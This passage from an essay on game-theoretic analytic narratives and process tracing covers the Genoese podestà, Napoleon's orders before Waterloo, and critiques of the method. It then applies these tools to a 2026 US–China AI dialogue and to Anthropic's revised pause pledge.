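| What happens | Clan 1 | Clan 2 | Podestà |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clan 1 makes no challenge | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Clan 2 gives way, and the podestà colludes with clan 1 | 80 | 10 | 15 |
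| Clan 2 fights, and the podestà joins clan 2 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| Clan 2 fights, and the podestà joins clan 1 | 70 | 5 | 8 |

We solve the game by starting with the last decision. If there is a fight, the podestà joins clan 2, because that gets him 12 rather than 8. Clan 2 therefore fights if clan 1 challenges it, since it gets 40 by fighting and 10 by giving way. Clan 1 expects this and doesn't challenge, because challenging would get it 20 instead of 50.

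Oddly, the podestà's willingness to collude helps keep the peace. Without it, clan 2 might lose little by giving way and not bother to fight, so clan 1 would have less to fear. The peace also depends on the podestà's rewards. If he got 14 instead of 8 for joining clan 1 in a fight, he would join. Clan 2 would then give way if challenged, so clan 1 would challenge it.

A narrative of the peaceful years can describe the podestà's powers and terms of employment, but those don't explain why armed clans obeyed him. Greif argues that each clan feared what the others would do if it disobeyed. From this explanation, a historian also knows to check whether the podestà's pay and soldiers gave him a reason to side with a clan under attack.

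The evidence for Greif's explanation is uneven. Mongin (2016) reports in *What Are Analytic Narratives?* that Greif supports his account of the podestà by discussing other Italian cities. But his explanation of 1164 assumes that clans weighed the profits of control against the burden of defence, and the record contains no independent evidence that they did. Critics have also objected that the Emperor, not the Genoese, decided to introduce the podestà. Even if they are right, we still need to explain why the Genoese made the arrangement work.

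### What Napoleon ordered before Waterloo

Genoa's clans are abstract players, and moves such as "challenge" and "fight" don't closely match anything chroniclers recorded. A military campaign has named commanders who made decisions on known dates, so Mongin (2017), in *A game-theoretic analysis of the Waterloo campaign*, chose one of the most heavily studied campaigns in history.

In June 1815 Napoleon led 124,000 men into Belgium against Wellington's 93,000 and Blücher's 118,000 Prussians, hoping to defeat the two armies separately. He beat Blücher at Ligny on 16 June. The next day he sent Marshal Grouchy with about 30,000 men after the Prussians. On 18 June Grouchy fought the Prussian rear guard at Wavre while other Prussian troops marched to Waterloo and helped Wellington win.

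Historians have argued ever since about Grouchy's orders, which Napoleon gave aloud. In exile, Napoleon blamed Grouchy for not being at Waterloo. The Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz thought Napoleon had only told Grouchy to pursue a beaten enemy and had misjudged where that enemy was going. Clausewitz was not neutral, since he had been chief of staff to the rear guard at Wavre. A minority of historians think Napoleon also told Grouchy to keep the Prussians away from Wellington.

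Mongin models the decision as a zero-sum game, in which whatever helps Napoleon hurts Blücher equally. Napoleon can keep his army together, send Grouchy to block the way to Wellington, or send him in pursuit. Blücher can join Wellington or return to Germany. In this simplified version, with invented numbers, each cell shows how well the campaign goes for Napoleon on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Blücher joins Wellington | Blücher returns to Germany |
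|---|---|---|
| Keep the army together | 30 | 90 |
| Send Grouchy to block | 50 | 60 |
| Send Grouchy to pursue | 10 | 75 |

Blocking guarantees Napoleon at least 50, while the other choices could leave him with 30 or 10. If Napoleon blocks, Blücher does better to join Wellington, which holds Napoleon to 50, so these two choices are an equilibrium. In Mongin's full model, Blücher knows how badly Ligny weakened the Prussians but Napoleon doesn't, and the equilibrium is the same under suitable conditions. Dividing the army could therefore have been a cautious decision rather than the blunder that most historians since Clausewitz have seen.

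The conclusion depends on an assumption that military historians can argue about. If a united French army would have scored 55 instead of 30 against both allies, Napoleon should have kept it together.

Mongin also uses the game to fill a gap in the documents. Blocking was the rational choice, which makes it more likely that Napoleon ordered it. This inference assumes that Napoleon chose rationally, so it can't also be evidence that he did. Grouchy's dispatch from late on 17 June is better evidence that Napoleon ordered blocking. Grouchy wrote that he would try to keep the Prussians from reaching Wellington, which suggests that Napoleon had mentioned it.

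Another weakness of the model is that Mongin treats Napoleon and Grouchy as one player to keep the game to two. Yet he partly explains the defeat by saying that Grouchy may have misunderstood the plan, which can't happen if the two men are a single player. Bates and colleagues say an analyst should reject a theory if they have to appeal too often to forces outside the model. One such appeal isn't enough to reject it, but this one concerns the central event.

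An older military example shows how new evidence can undermine a game model. In 1954 the American officer O. G. Haywood analysed a turning point of the 1944 Normandy campaign as a contest between General Bradley and the German commander, von Kluge, each uncertain of the other's choice. Historians later discovered that Bradley had known von Kluge's orders, because the Allies had broken the Enigma code. Anyone who models a recent dispute over AI should expect similar surprises when secret intelligence files are released.

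### Elster's critique and the replies

The best-known attack on the 1998 book is the social theorist Jon Elster's review, "Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition" (Elster 2000). He objected that the five authors had attributed motives to historical actors without enough evidence, portrayed them as too rational, and fitted their stories to events after the fact. They replied in the same issue of the journal, and later that year Bates and colleagues answered three other critics.

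The objection about motives is strongest where records are thin. The Genoa model assumes that clans weighed profits against the burden of defence because its explanation depends on their doing so. Hédoin (2017), in *History, Analytic Narratives and the Rules-in-Equilibrium View of Institutions*, defends using preferences and beliefs that the analyst derives rather than observes. That seems reasonable if the derived preferences also account for something the clans did besides fighting the civil war, since a motive inferred only from the war can't explain it.

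Levi and Weingast concede more about rationality than the original book did. They accept that emotions such as resentment can help explain people's choices, as long as the explanation produces new predictions about the wider outcome. They add that behavioural economics could replace the assumption of rational choice, though they haven't tried this themselves.

Weingast and two co-authors explained the outbreak of the American Revolution as an equilibrium in which mistaken beliefs confirm themselves. American colonists who already distrusted Britain read the worst into whatever it did, and came to think a large rebellion was inevitable. Governments in the hypergames described earlier can get stuck in mistaken beliefs in the same way.

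The third objection is fundamental to the method, and Bates and colleagues admit most of the facts behind it. They say they usually know a good deal about a case before they build the model, then revise the model as they learn more. They think most social science works this way, and that its practitioners should stop pretending to deduce everything first. This is an honest description of research, but it means that a model isn't tested by how well it fits the facts used to build it.

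### One case at a time, and nothing new?

Other critics asked what anybody can learn from a model built for one case. Levi and Weingast call this the approach's "Achilles' heel". They answer that even if analysts can't test the main claim about a unique event, they may be able to test other implications of the same model.

For example, Weingast and the economist Douglass North argued that England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 made the government's promises believable, because Parliament could now hold it to them. The revolution happened only once, but their argument can still be checked against debt figures. If lenders trusted the government more, it should have been able to borrow more, and public debt did rise from about 5% of national income to 40% in eight years. The rise doesn't prove the argument, since debt can increase for other reasons, such as war, but flat or falling debt could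 have counted against it.

Weingast's chapter in the 1998 book concerns the decades before the American Civil War. He argues that admitting free and slave states in equal numbers gave the South a veto in the Senate, which helped hold the country together until the arrangement broke down in the 1850s. The sociologist Theda Skocpol pointed out that this leaves out many causes of the war. Weingast replied that the lost balance lay behind several causes that historians treat as separate, and that it explains, for instance, why Democratic leaders supported the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, which proved disastrous for their party. According to Bates and colleagues, historians had described the late-night meetings behind the act without asking why the leaders gave in. That is a sweeping claim about historians, but asking a neglected question is a contribution even if Weingast's answer is wrong.

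The political scientist Sunita Parikh thought the book was less novel than it appeared, and the authors largely agreed. One of them, Levi, wrote in 2002 that its essays "do not represent a breakthrough".

Mongin thinks analytic narratives are new because they use formal models, since traditional historians already rely on common-sense ideas about rational behaviour. Levi and Weingast disagree that a formal model is necessary and accept theory that could be formalised, but they insist on testable implications. They don't count a case study with a story and a model but no testable implications as an analytic narrative, and say they have both written many such case studies.

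### Guarding against the known ending

An analyst can easily find a game whose outcome matches what happened. A state can rank the four outcomes of a two-state race from best to worst in 24 ways, and in half of them it prefers mutual racing (P) to restraining alone (S). Whenever both states have this preference, mutual racing is an equilibrium. An analyst who knows only that both states raced can therefore choose among 12 rankings for each state, or 144 combinations, of which the prisoner's dilemma is only one. Greif's game with the podestà has seven possible outcomes, which each player could rank in 5,040 ways.

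One precaution is to establish preferences from evidence other than the decision in question. Napoleon's willingness to take risks matters to the Waterloo game, and Mongin suggests judging it from his whole career, in which he had gambled and usually won. For a government, the equivalent evidence might be budget requests and internal papers from the years before a negotiation.

Researchers should also test an explanation against facts other than the ones it was meant to explain. The political scientist Monika Nalepa studied why some communist parties in eastern Europe gave up power in return for a promise that their officials could keep public careers, and why the opposition kept that promise. She argues that communist secret police had infiltrated the opposition, so its leaders feared that a purge would expose their own people. If so, communists with many informers should have been more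 confident of getting a deal. They did begin negotiating earlier in Poland and Hungary, where infiltration was deeper, than in Czechoslovakia. The dates of the talks weren't part of the original puzzle, so they provide some independent support for her explanation.

An analyst can also apply the same game to other cases. Frank Zagare used one three-player crisis game for several episodes between 1879 and 1914. A challenger threatens a country that has a protector, and the threatened country can switch sides if the protector lets it down. Mongin finds the threat of switching plausible for the earlier crises, but in July 1914 France was very unlikely to threaten Britain with an alliance with Germany. Applying the game to several crises exposed a weak assumption that might have gone unnoticed in a single study.

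Mongin notes that broad subjects, such as a century of civil peace, require so much simplification that the model can become arbitrary. A model of a single decision by a named person is easier to check, but it may add little to what historians already know. For AI policy, "Why did Washington and Beijing race?" is probably too broad. "Why did Washington accept an incident channel without inspections in September 2026?" is narrow enough that historians could settle some of the model's assumptions from minutes and drafts, once those become available.

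Like any modeller, an analyst should write down the game's implications before the archive is searched. The analyst could also ask someone who doesn't know which answer the model favours to do the search.

### What an arms-control case would have to establish

Suppose an analyst wants to draw lessons for AI from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The analyst would first have to find out whether Moscow would have kept its missiles if it had been certain that Washington was destroying its own, because that determines whether inspections had to deter cheating or mainly provide reassurance. The analyst might learn this from records of what Soviet leaders told one another before the signing, but not from speeches at the ceremony or from the fact that both sides signed and then destroyed their missiles.

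Even a good explanation of the historical case might not carry over to AI, because the payoffs could differ. A state that hid a few missiles would still have faced an enemy that had thousands of nuclear weapons and could respond for years afterwards. But a secret AI breakout might leave the rival no chance to respond. Analysts would therefore have to estimate how much a state expected to gain from cheating successfully, and for how long, before comparing the two cases.

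If nobody cheated, the inspection record doesn't show how likely inspectors were to catch a cheat. The study should instead use each government's own estimate of its chance of catching a cheat in time to respond, which is also a required input to the model of a secret AI breakout. It should record what each side feared inspectors would learn, since Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that this fear alone can prevent an agreement.

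Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the missiles, so the coffee agreement may be a better guide in this respect. American support for the agreement is puzzling if the United States is modeled as a single player that wants cheap coffee, but it makes sense once the State Department and the coffee companies are treated as separate players. A study meant to inform AI policy would likewise have to show who inside each country could block an agreement, who would profit from it, and whether the government could make its own companies comply.

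The analyst should also try to explain how the agreement ended. If fear of communism brought the United States into the coffee agreement, American support should have weakened as that fear faded. The organisation's quotas did collapse in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. A game that accounts for the signing in 1987 should also show which payoff, or which belief about detection, had changed by 2019.

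## Testing a strategic explanation of an AI policy episode: process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal explanation of a single case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. An analytic narrative builds a game to explain one case, but process tracing can also test a game built for another purpose, such as RAND's model of the AI race.

Political scientists already use process tracing informally. In *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* (2016), Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine surveyed 182 journal articles that presented formal models of international relations or comparative politics. Of the 128 that included any evidence, 72 used qualitative evidence such as case histories and quotations. Authors often described this evidence as merely speculative but still relied on it to persuade readers.

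Lorentzen and colleagues want clearer standards for process tracing because a statistical test usually shows only that two things go together, while a model is also meant to explain how one leads to the other. One well-known model, for example, implies that democracies break down in unequal countries because the rich want to escape high taxes. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined seven breakdowns in very unequal countries and found signs of that motive in only two. So even if inequality and breakdown always went together, the model would give the wrong reason for most of these cases.

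### From a game to a list of steps

Suppose someone claims that state A is in a stag hunt and races only because it doesn't trust state B. If so, a historian with full access to A's records should find that:

1. before deciding, officials believed that mutual restraint would be better for A than racing alone (R above T);
2. they doubted that B would hold back, and said so in private as well as in speeches;
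3. they discussed holding back, and feared what B would do with a lead;
4. they decided to race after this discussion, not before it;
5. they reconsidered if they later got good evidence that B was holding back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, A's officials might also doubt B, fear its lead and decide to race. But they would want to race even if they were certain that B was holding back, so only steps 1 and 5 distinguish the two games. Quotations about distrust of China mostly concern steps 2 and 3, so collecting more of them does little to show which game fits.

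The sequence of events is often easier to establish than the motives. If A's leaders ordered a crash programme in March and first heard about B's programme in June, fear of B's programme can't explain their decision.

Step 1 is an assumption of the model, and step 4 is one of its implications. Lorentzen and colleagues advise analysts to keep the two apart. They think the best way to criticise an assumption is to show that a more accurate one would change the conclusion. Rodrik uses the same test to decide whether an assumption is critical. For example, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. Their disagreement is a serious objection to treating the United States as a single player only if the model's result depends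 on which of them prevails.

### Four tests

In a 1997 guide to research methods, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests that evidence can provide. They are easiest to explain with a murder investigation.

In a hoop test, the analyst looks for evidence that should exist if the explanation is true. Someone who committed a murder in London must have been in London, so an alibi in Paris clears a suspect. But being in London proves little, because millions of other people were there too. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were true, such as a suspect standing over the body with a gun that has just been fired. Its absence does little to clear a suspect, since most murderers leave the scene. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, as clear video of the murder would. A straw in the wind, such as an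 old quarrel with the victim, makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.

Bayesian analysts replace these categories with probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks two explanations are equally likely, and that a certain memo would exist with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second. If the memo turns up, the probability of the first explanation becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

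or 75%. If a search of the complete record shows that no such memo exists, it falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. The same calculation shows how the four tests differ. The probabilities here are invented, and the analyst again starts at even odds:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival explanation is true | Confidence if the evidence exists | Confidence if it doesn't |
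|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

A second, independent memo of the same kind would raise the probability from 75% to 90%. But ten newspaper articles that all quote the same White House fact sheet count as only one piece of evidence.

### Choosing a case that can separate the explanations

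Lorentzen and colleagues recommend choosing a case that matches the model's assumptions as closely as possible, because supporters of the model can fairly dismiss a failure anywhere else. They also recommend a case in which rival explanations predict different things. Thad Dunning, for example, argued that oil money can protect democracy in an unequal country, because the government doesn't have to tax the rich. In countries without oil, or with evenly spread incomes, his model and an earlier model about inequality predict the same behaviour. He therefore studied Venezuela, which had both oil and great inequality.

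Some cases also produce more revealing documents. Hein Goemans and Mark Fey wanted to test whether insecure leaders take military gambles that lower their country's chances overall but raise the odds of a decisive victory. They chose Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders had said they might not stay in power without a peace that brought rewards for the public. Leaders with secure jobs would have had no reason to discuss this, so researchers couldn't have used their papers to test the model. In a 2016 article, Goemans and William Spaniel also recommended combining formal models with process tracing.

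By these standards, the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a poor case for finding out which game the two countries are in. The dialogue and its incident channel require almost nothing of either country, so states in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken could all have agreed to them. The case is better suited to the narrower question of why the two governments agreed to talk about AI at all.

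### What three explanations predict about the September dialogue

One explanation is that both governments feared a catastrophe and wanted to make it less likely. Another is that the dialogue was part of a bargain over trade. A third is that leaders were responding to pressure at home.

| | Shared fear | Trade bargaining | Domestic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials believed | An AI disaster was a serious risk to both countries | AI talks could help win lower tariffs, fewer chip controls or a longer truce | Voters or companies wanted the government to act |
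| Who led the talks | Security and technical officials | Trade officials | Whoever could deliver an announcement |
| When | After alarming tests or accidents | Alongside tariff talks and truce deadlines | Before an election or after a public scare |
| What followed | Agreed definitions, staff and drills, even if trade talks went badly | AI talks that sped up or stalled with trade talks | Announcements with few details |

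Anyone who fills in this table today already knows what happened in September and November, so the predictions about documents that are still secret are a fairer test than the predictions about press releases.

### Grading the public evidence

The order of events rules out the version of the domestic explanation in which Dario Amodei's public call for a slowdown prompted the dialogue. He made the call on 12 September, but Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters had reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July. The call may still have affected what the governments announced.

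The trade explanation passes a hoop test, because it would be hard to defend if trade officials had played no part. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, shortly before the summit.

How much the trade setting supports the trade-bargaining explanation depends on how frightened governments would have behaved. Suppose the AI talks would begin inside trade negotiations with probability 0.6 if trade bargaining explains them. Someone who expects frightened governments to use security officials instead might put the probability at 0.2 if shared fear explains them. Starting from even odds between the two explanations, that person should now be 75% confident in trade bargaining. Someone else might put the probability under shared fear at 0.5, because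 the trade teams were already meeting regularly and were the obvious channel for any new subject. That person's confidence in trade bargaining should rise only to about 55%.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh of the summit's eight results, after tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and before the loan of two pandas. The list may reflect a package deal, but summits usually announce unrelated items together. A statement by either government that it gave something up in return for the dialogue would be a smoking gun for the trade explanation, but neither has made one.

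There is evidence that China had a motive. After the May summit in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that China wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new American tariffs and export controls. If Beijing hoped that AI talks would win it access to advanced chips, it was disappointed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by November the US Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese access to such chips through data centres abroad.

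President Trump's statements count against the shared-fear explanation if it requires both leaders to have been afraid. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he had urged American companies a few weeks earlier not to slow down. Before the summit he said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi Jinping, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

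The strategic explanation may require only that some powerful officials were afraid. A Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), describes Bessent as focusing on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. This may be evidence of fear, since a negotiator who only wanted something to announce could have settled for a dialogue. But Bessent was also the chief trade negotiator, and he may have wanted the channel because it, too, would make a good announcement.

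The domestic explanation fits the events of September poorly. If Trump had been trying to reassure voters worried about AI before the November midterms, he probably wouldn't have promised to leave policy alone. He might have been responding to companies that opposed new rules, but then it's unclear why he agreed to a dialogue. Anyone who uses this explanation has to say who was pressing the government and what they wanted, because some domestic group will favour almost any decision.

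The two governments described the dialogue in almost the same way, apart from the different names discussed earlier. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the two countries will use it to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI", short for superintelligence. The Chinese list has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", which suggests that officials negotiated the text together. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. All three explanations predict a vague text that each side can present in its own way, so the wording is at most weak ("straw in the wind") evidence for any of them.

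### What happened by December

In its list, China promised another exchange "in November 2026", and in its fact sheet, the United States promised one "by November". Whether this happened depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' next meeting. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but by early December neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue.

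Lorentzen and colleagues warn about choices of this kind. In a study of the Korean War, Branislav Slantchev measured military power by the number of troops in or near Korea, and concluded that a clear Chinese threat could have deterred the United States in September 1950 but not in October. If he had counted China's whole army and all American forces in Asia, he would have concluded that the threat could have worked in October too. An analyst of the AI dialogue should likewise report both measures, or decide which to use before looking at the evidence.

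The trade bodies moved faster. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its farm group held two days of talks in Beijing later that month, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). This fits the view that trade mattered more to both governments than AI did, though farm purchases are also easier to discuss than AI. The faster pace doesn't show that the governments used AI talks to get a trade deal.

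Trump's position changed after Shenzhen. When he announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November, he said that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ mentions two developments that might explain the change. A series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm voters from both parties had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. The outages could have made him more afraid of AI or more afraid of voters, so they don't help us choose between these explanations. His announcement came after the election, when it could no longer win him votes. Whatever explains the guardrails may not explain the September dialogue, which he had agreed to while he still resisted new rules.

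The same day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, and that Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because China had already accepted a similar principle under another American president, its general statement is weak evidence of any new fear.

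If shared fear had been the main reason for the dialogue, the governments would probably have settled what counts as an incident, what each must report and who answers the call. They hadn't published any of this by early December, but that is only slight evidence against shared fear, since governments often keep such procedures secret. The White House was more specific at home. In early December it agreed deadlines with six AI companies, including 31 December for hiring outside auditors, according to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. This could reflect fear of AI, pressure from voters or both.

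On this evidence, trade negotiations explain where the governments held the talks and probably when. It is much less clear that trade was their reason for talking. Plausibly, officials already bargaining over tariffs added an arrangement on AI because it required few concessions, and some also thought it would make an accident less dangerous.

A better test of the trade explanation is coming, as the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, the trade explanation will look much weaker. If the AI talks stop as well, the explanation will look stronger, though a serious quarrel could also end talks that both sides had wanted for their own sake.

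### Papers that would settle more

The most useful documents are not public:

| Document | What an analyst should look for |
|---|---|
| Drafts from July to September, with each side's changes | An offer of AI talks in return for tariff cuts or a longer truce, which would favour trade bargaining |
| Each government's assessments of AI risk from before the talks | Warnings of serious danger and advice to contact the rival, which would favour shared fear |
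| White House polling and political memos | Advice to announce a dialogue because voters were worried, which would favour domestic pressure |
| Instructions for the incident channel | Definitions, named staff and drills, which would favour shared fear |

The drafts would probably be the most informative, because they would show who proposed the AI item and what the other side said. Minutes of the leaders' meetings could help too, but leaders also bargain in private.

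### Anthropic's pause pledge

A second episode concerns a company, Anthropic, rather than a state. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

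This seems to strongly support the claim that fear of rivals prevents restraint. The claim predicts the new condition, because a company that fears being overtaken can risk pausing only when it is well ahead. A company that simply wanted to win would have no reason to pause even then.

But Anthropic might also have dropped the promise to protect its revenue, or because it found its own safety standards unworkable. Either way, it could have blamed competitors, which sounds better than blaming profits, so the stated condition is weak evidence of its real reason. Board minutes and earlier drafts would be more useful, especially if they showed whether a model had come close to triggering a pause and whether staff had raised the problem of rivals before then. A later test would be whether Anthropic pauses when it has a clear lead and inadequate safeguards.

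Removing a promise is also not the same as racing. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have kept the promise once a pause became damaging. Competition doesn't prevent every voluntary step, since in September 2026 Anthropic offered to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. It may prevent only the steps that would make a company lose its position. Testing that would require comparing several companies' decisions, including cases where a company with close rivals kept a promise that threatened its position.

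### Strategic statements, missing archives and mixed motives

Politicians and companies choose their words for effect, so an analyst has to ask what a speaker stood to gain from a statement. Trump had reasons to dismiss the dangers of AI whatever he believed, since admitting fear might have unsettled investors or weakened his position with Xi. Lorentzen and colleagues still think such evidence can be useful, and suggest that people speak more freely after leaving office. Their example is Hans Blix, who led UN weapons inspections in Iraq and later admitted obscuring important information in his reports to the Security Council because he knew that American preferences would probably decide the outcome.

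Missing documents are a bigger problem when an episode is recent. *Qualitative Methods*, a guide for people who evaluate public programmes, advises analysts who can't find the evidence they expected to ask whether they had access to the full record. In the earlier example, the memo's absence from a complete record cut confidence in the first explanation from 50% to 33%. If a memo that exists had only a 5% chance of becoming public within three months, not having seen it by then would cut confidence only to 49.5%. Nearly all the evidence that the three explanations predict for September is similarly unlikely to become public so soon.

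Rival explanations don't always exclude each other, as Sherry Zaks shows in work that Collier (2011) recommends in a 2019 addendum. Beijing might have wanted a longer truce while Washington wanted warning of accidents, or the same officials might have wanted both.

The calculation has to allow for the possibility that both motives mattered. Suppose an analyst considers three explanations equally likely: only trade mattered, only fear mattered, or both did. The analyst expects the AI talks to begin inside trade negotiations with probability 0.6 if trade mattered, with or without fear, and 0.2 if only fear did. If the talks do begin there, the probability that trade mattered rises from 67% to 86%, but the probability that fear mattered falls only from 67% to 57%. An analyst who left out the third explanation would treat every sign of trade bargaining as being as strong evidence against fear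 as it is for trade.
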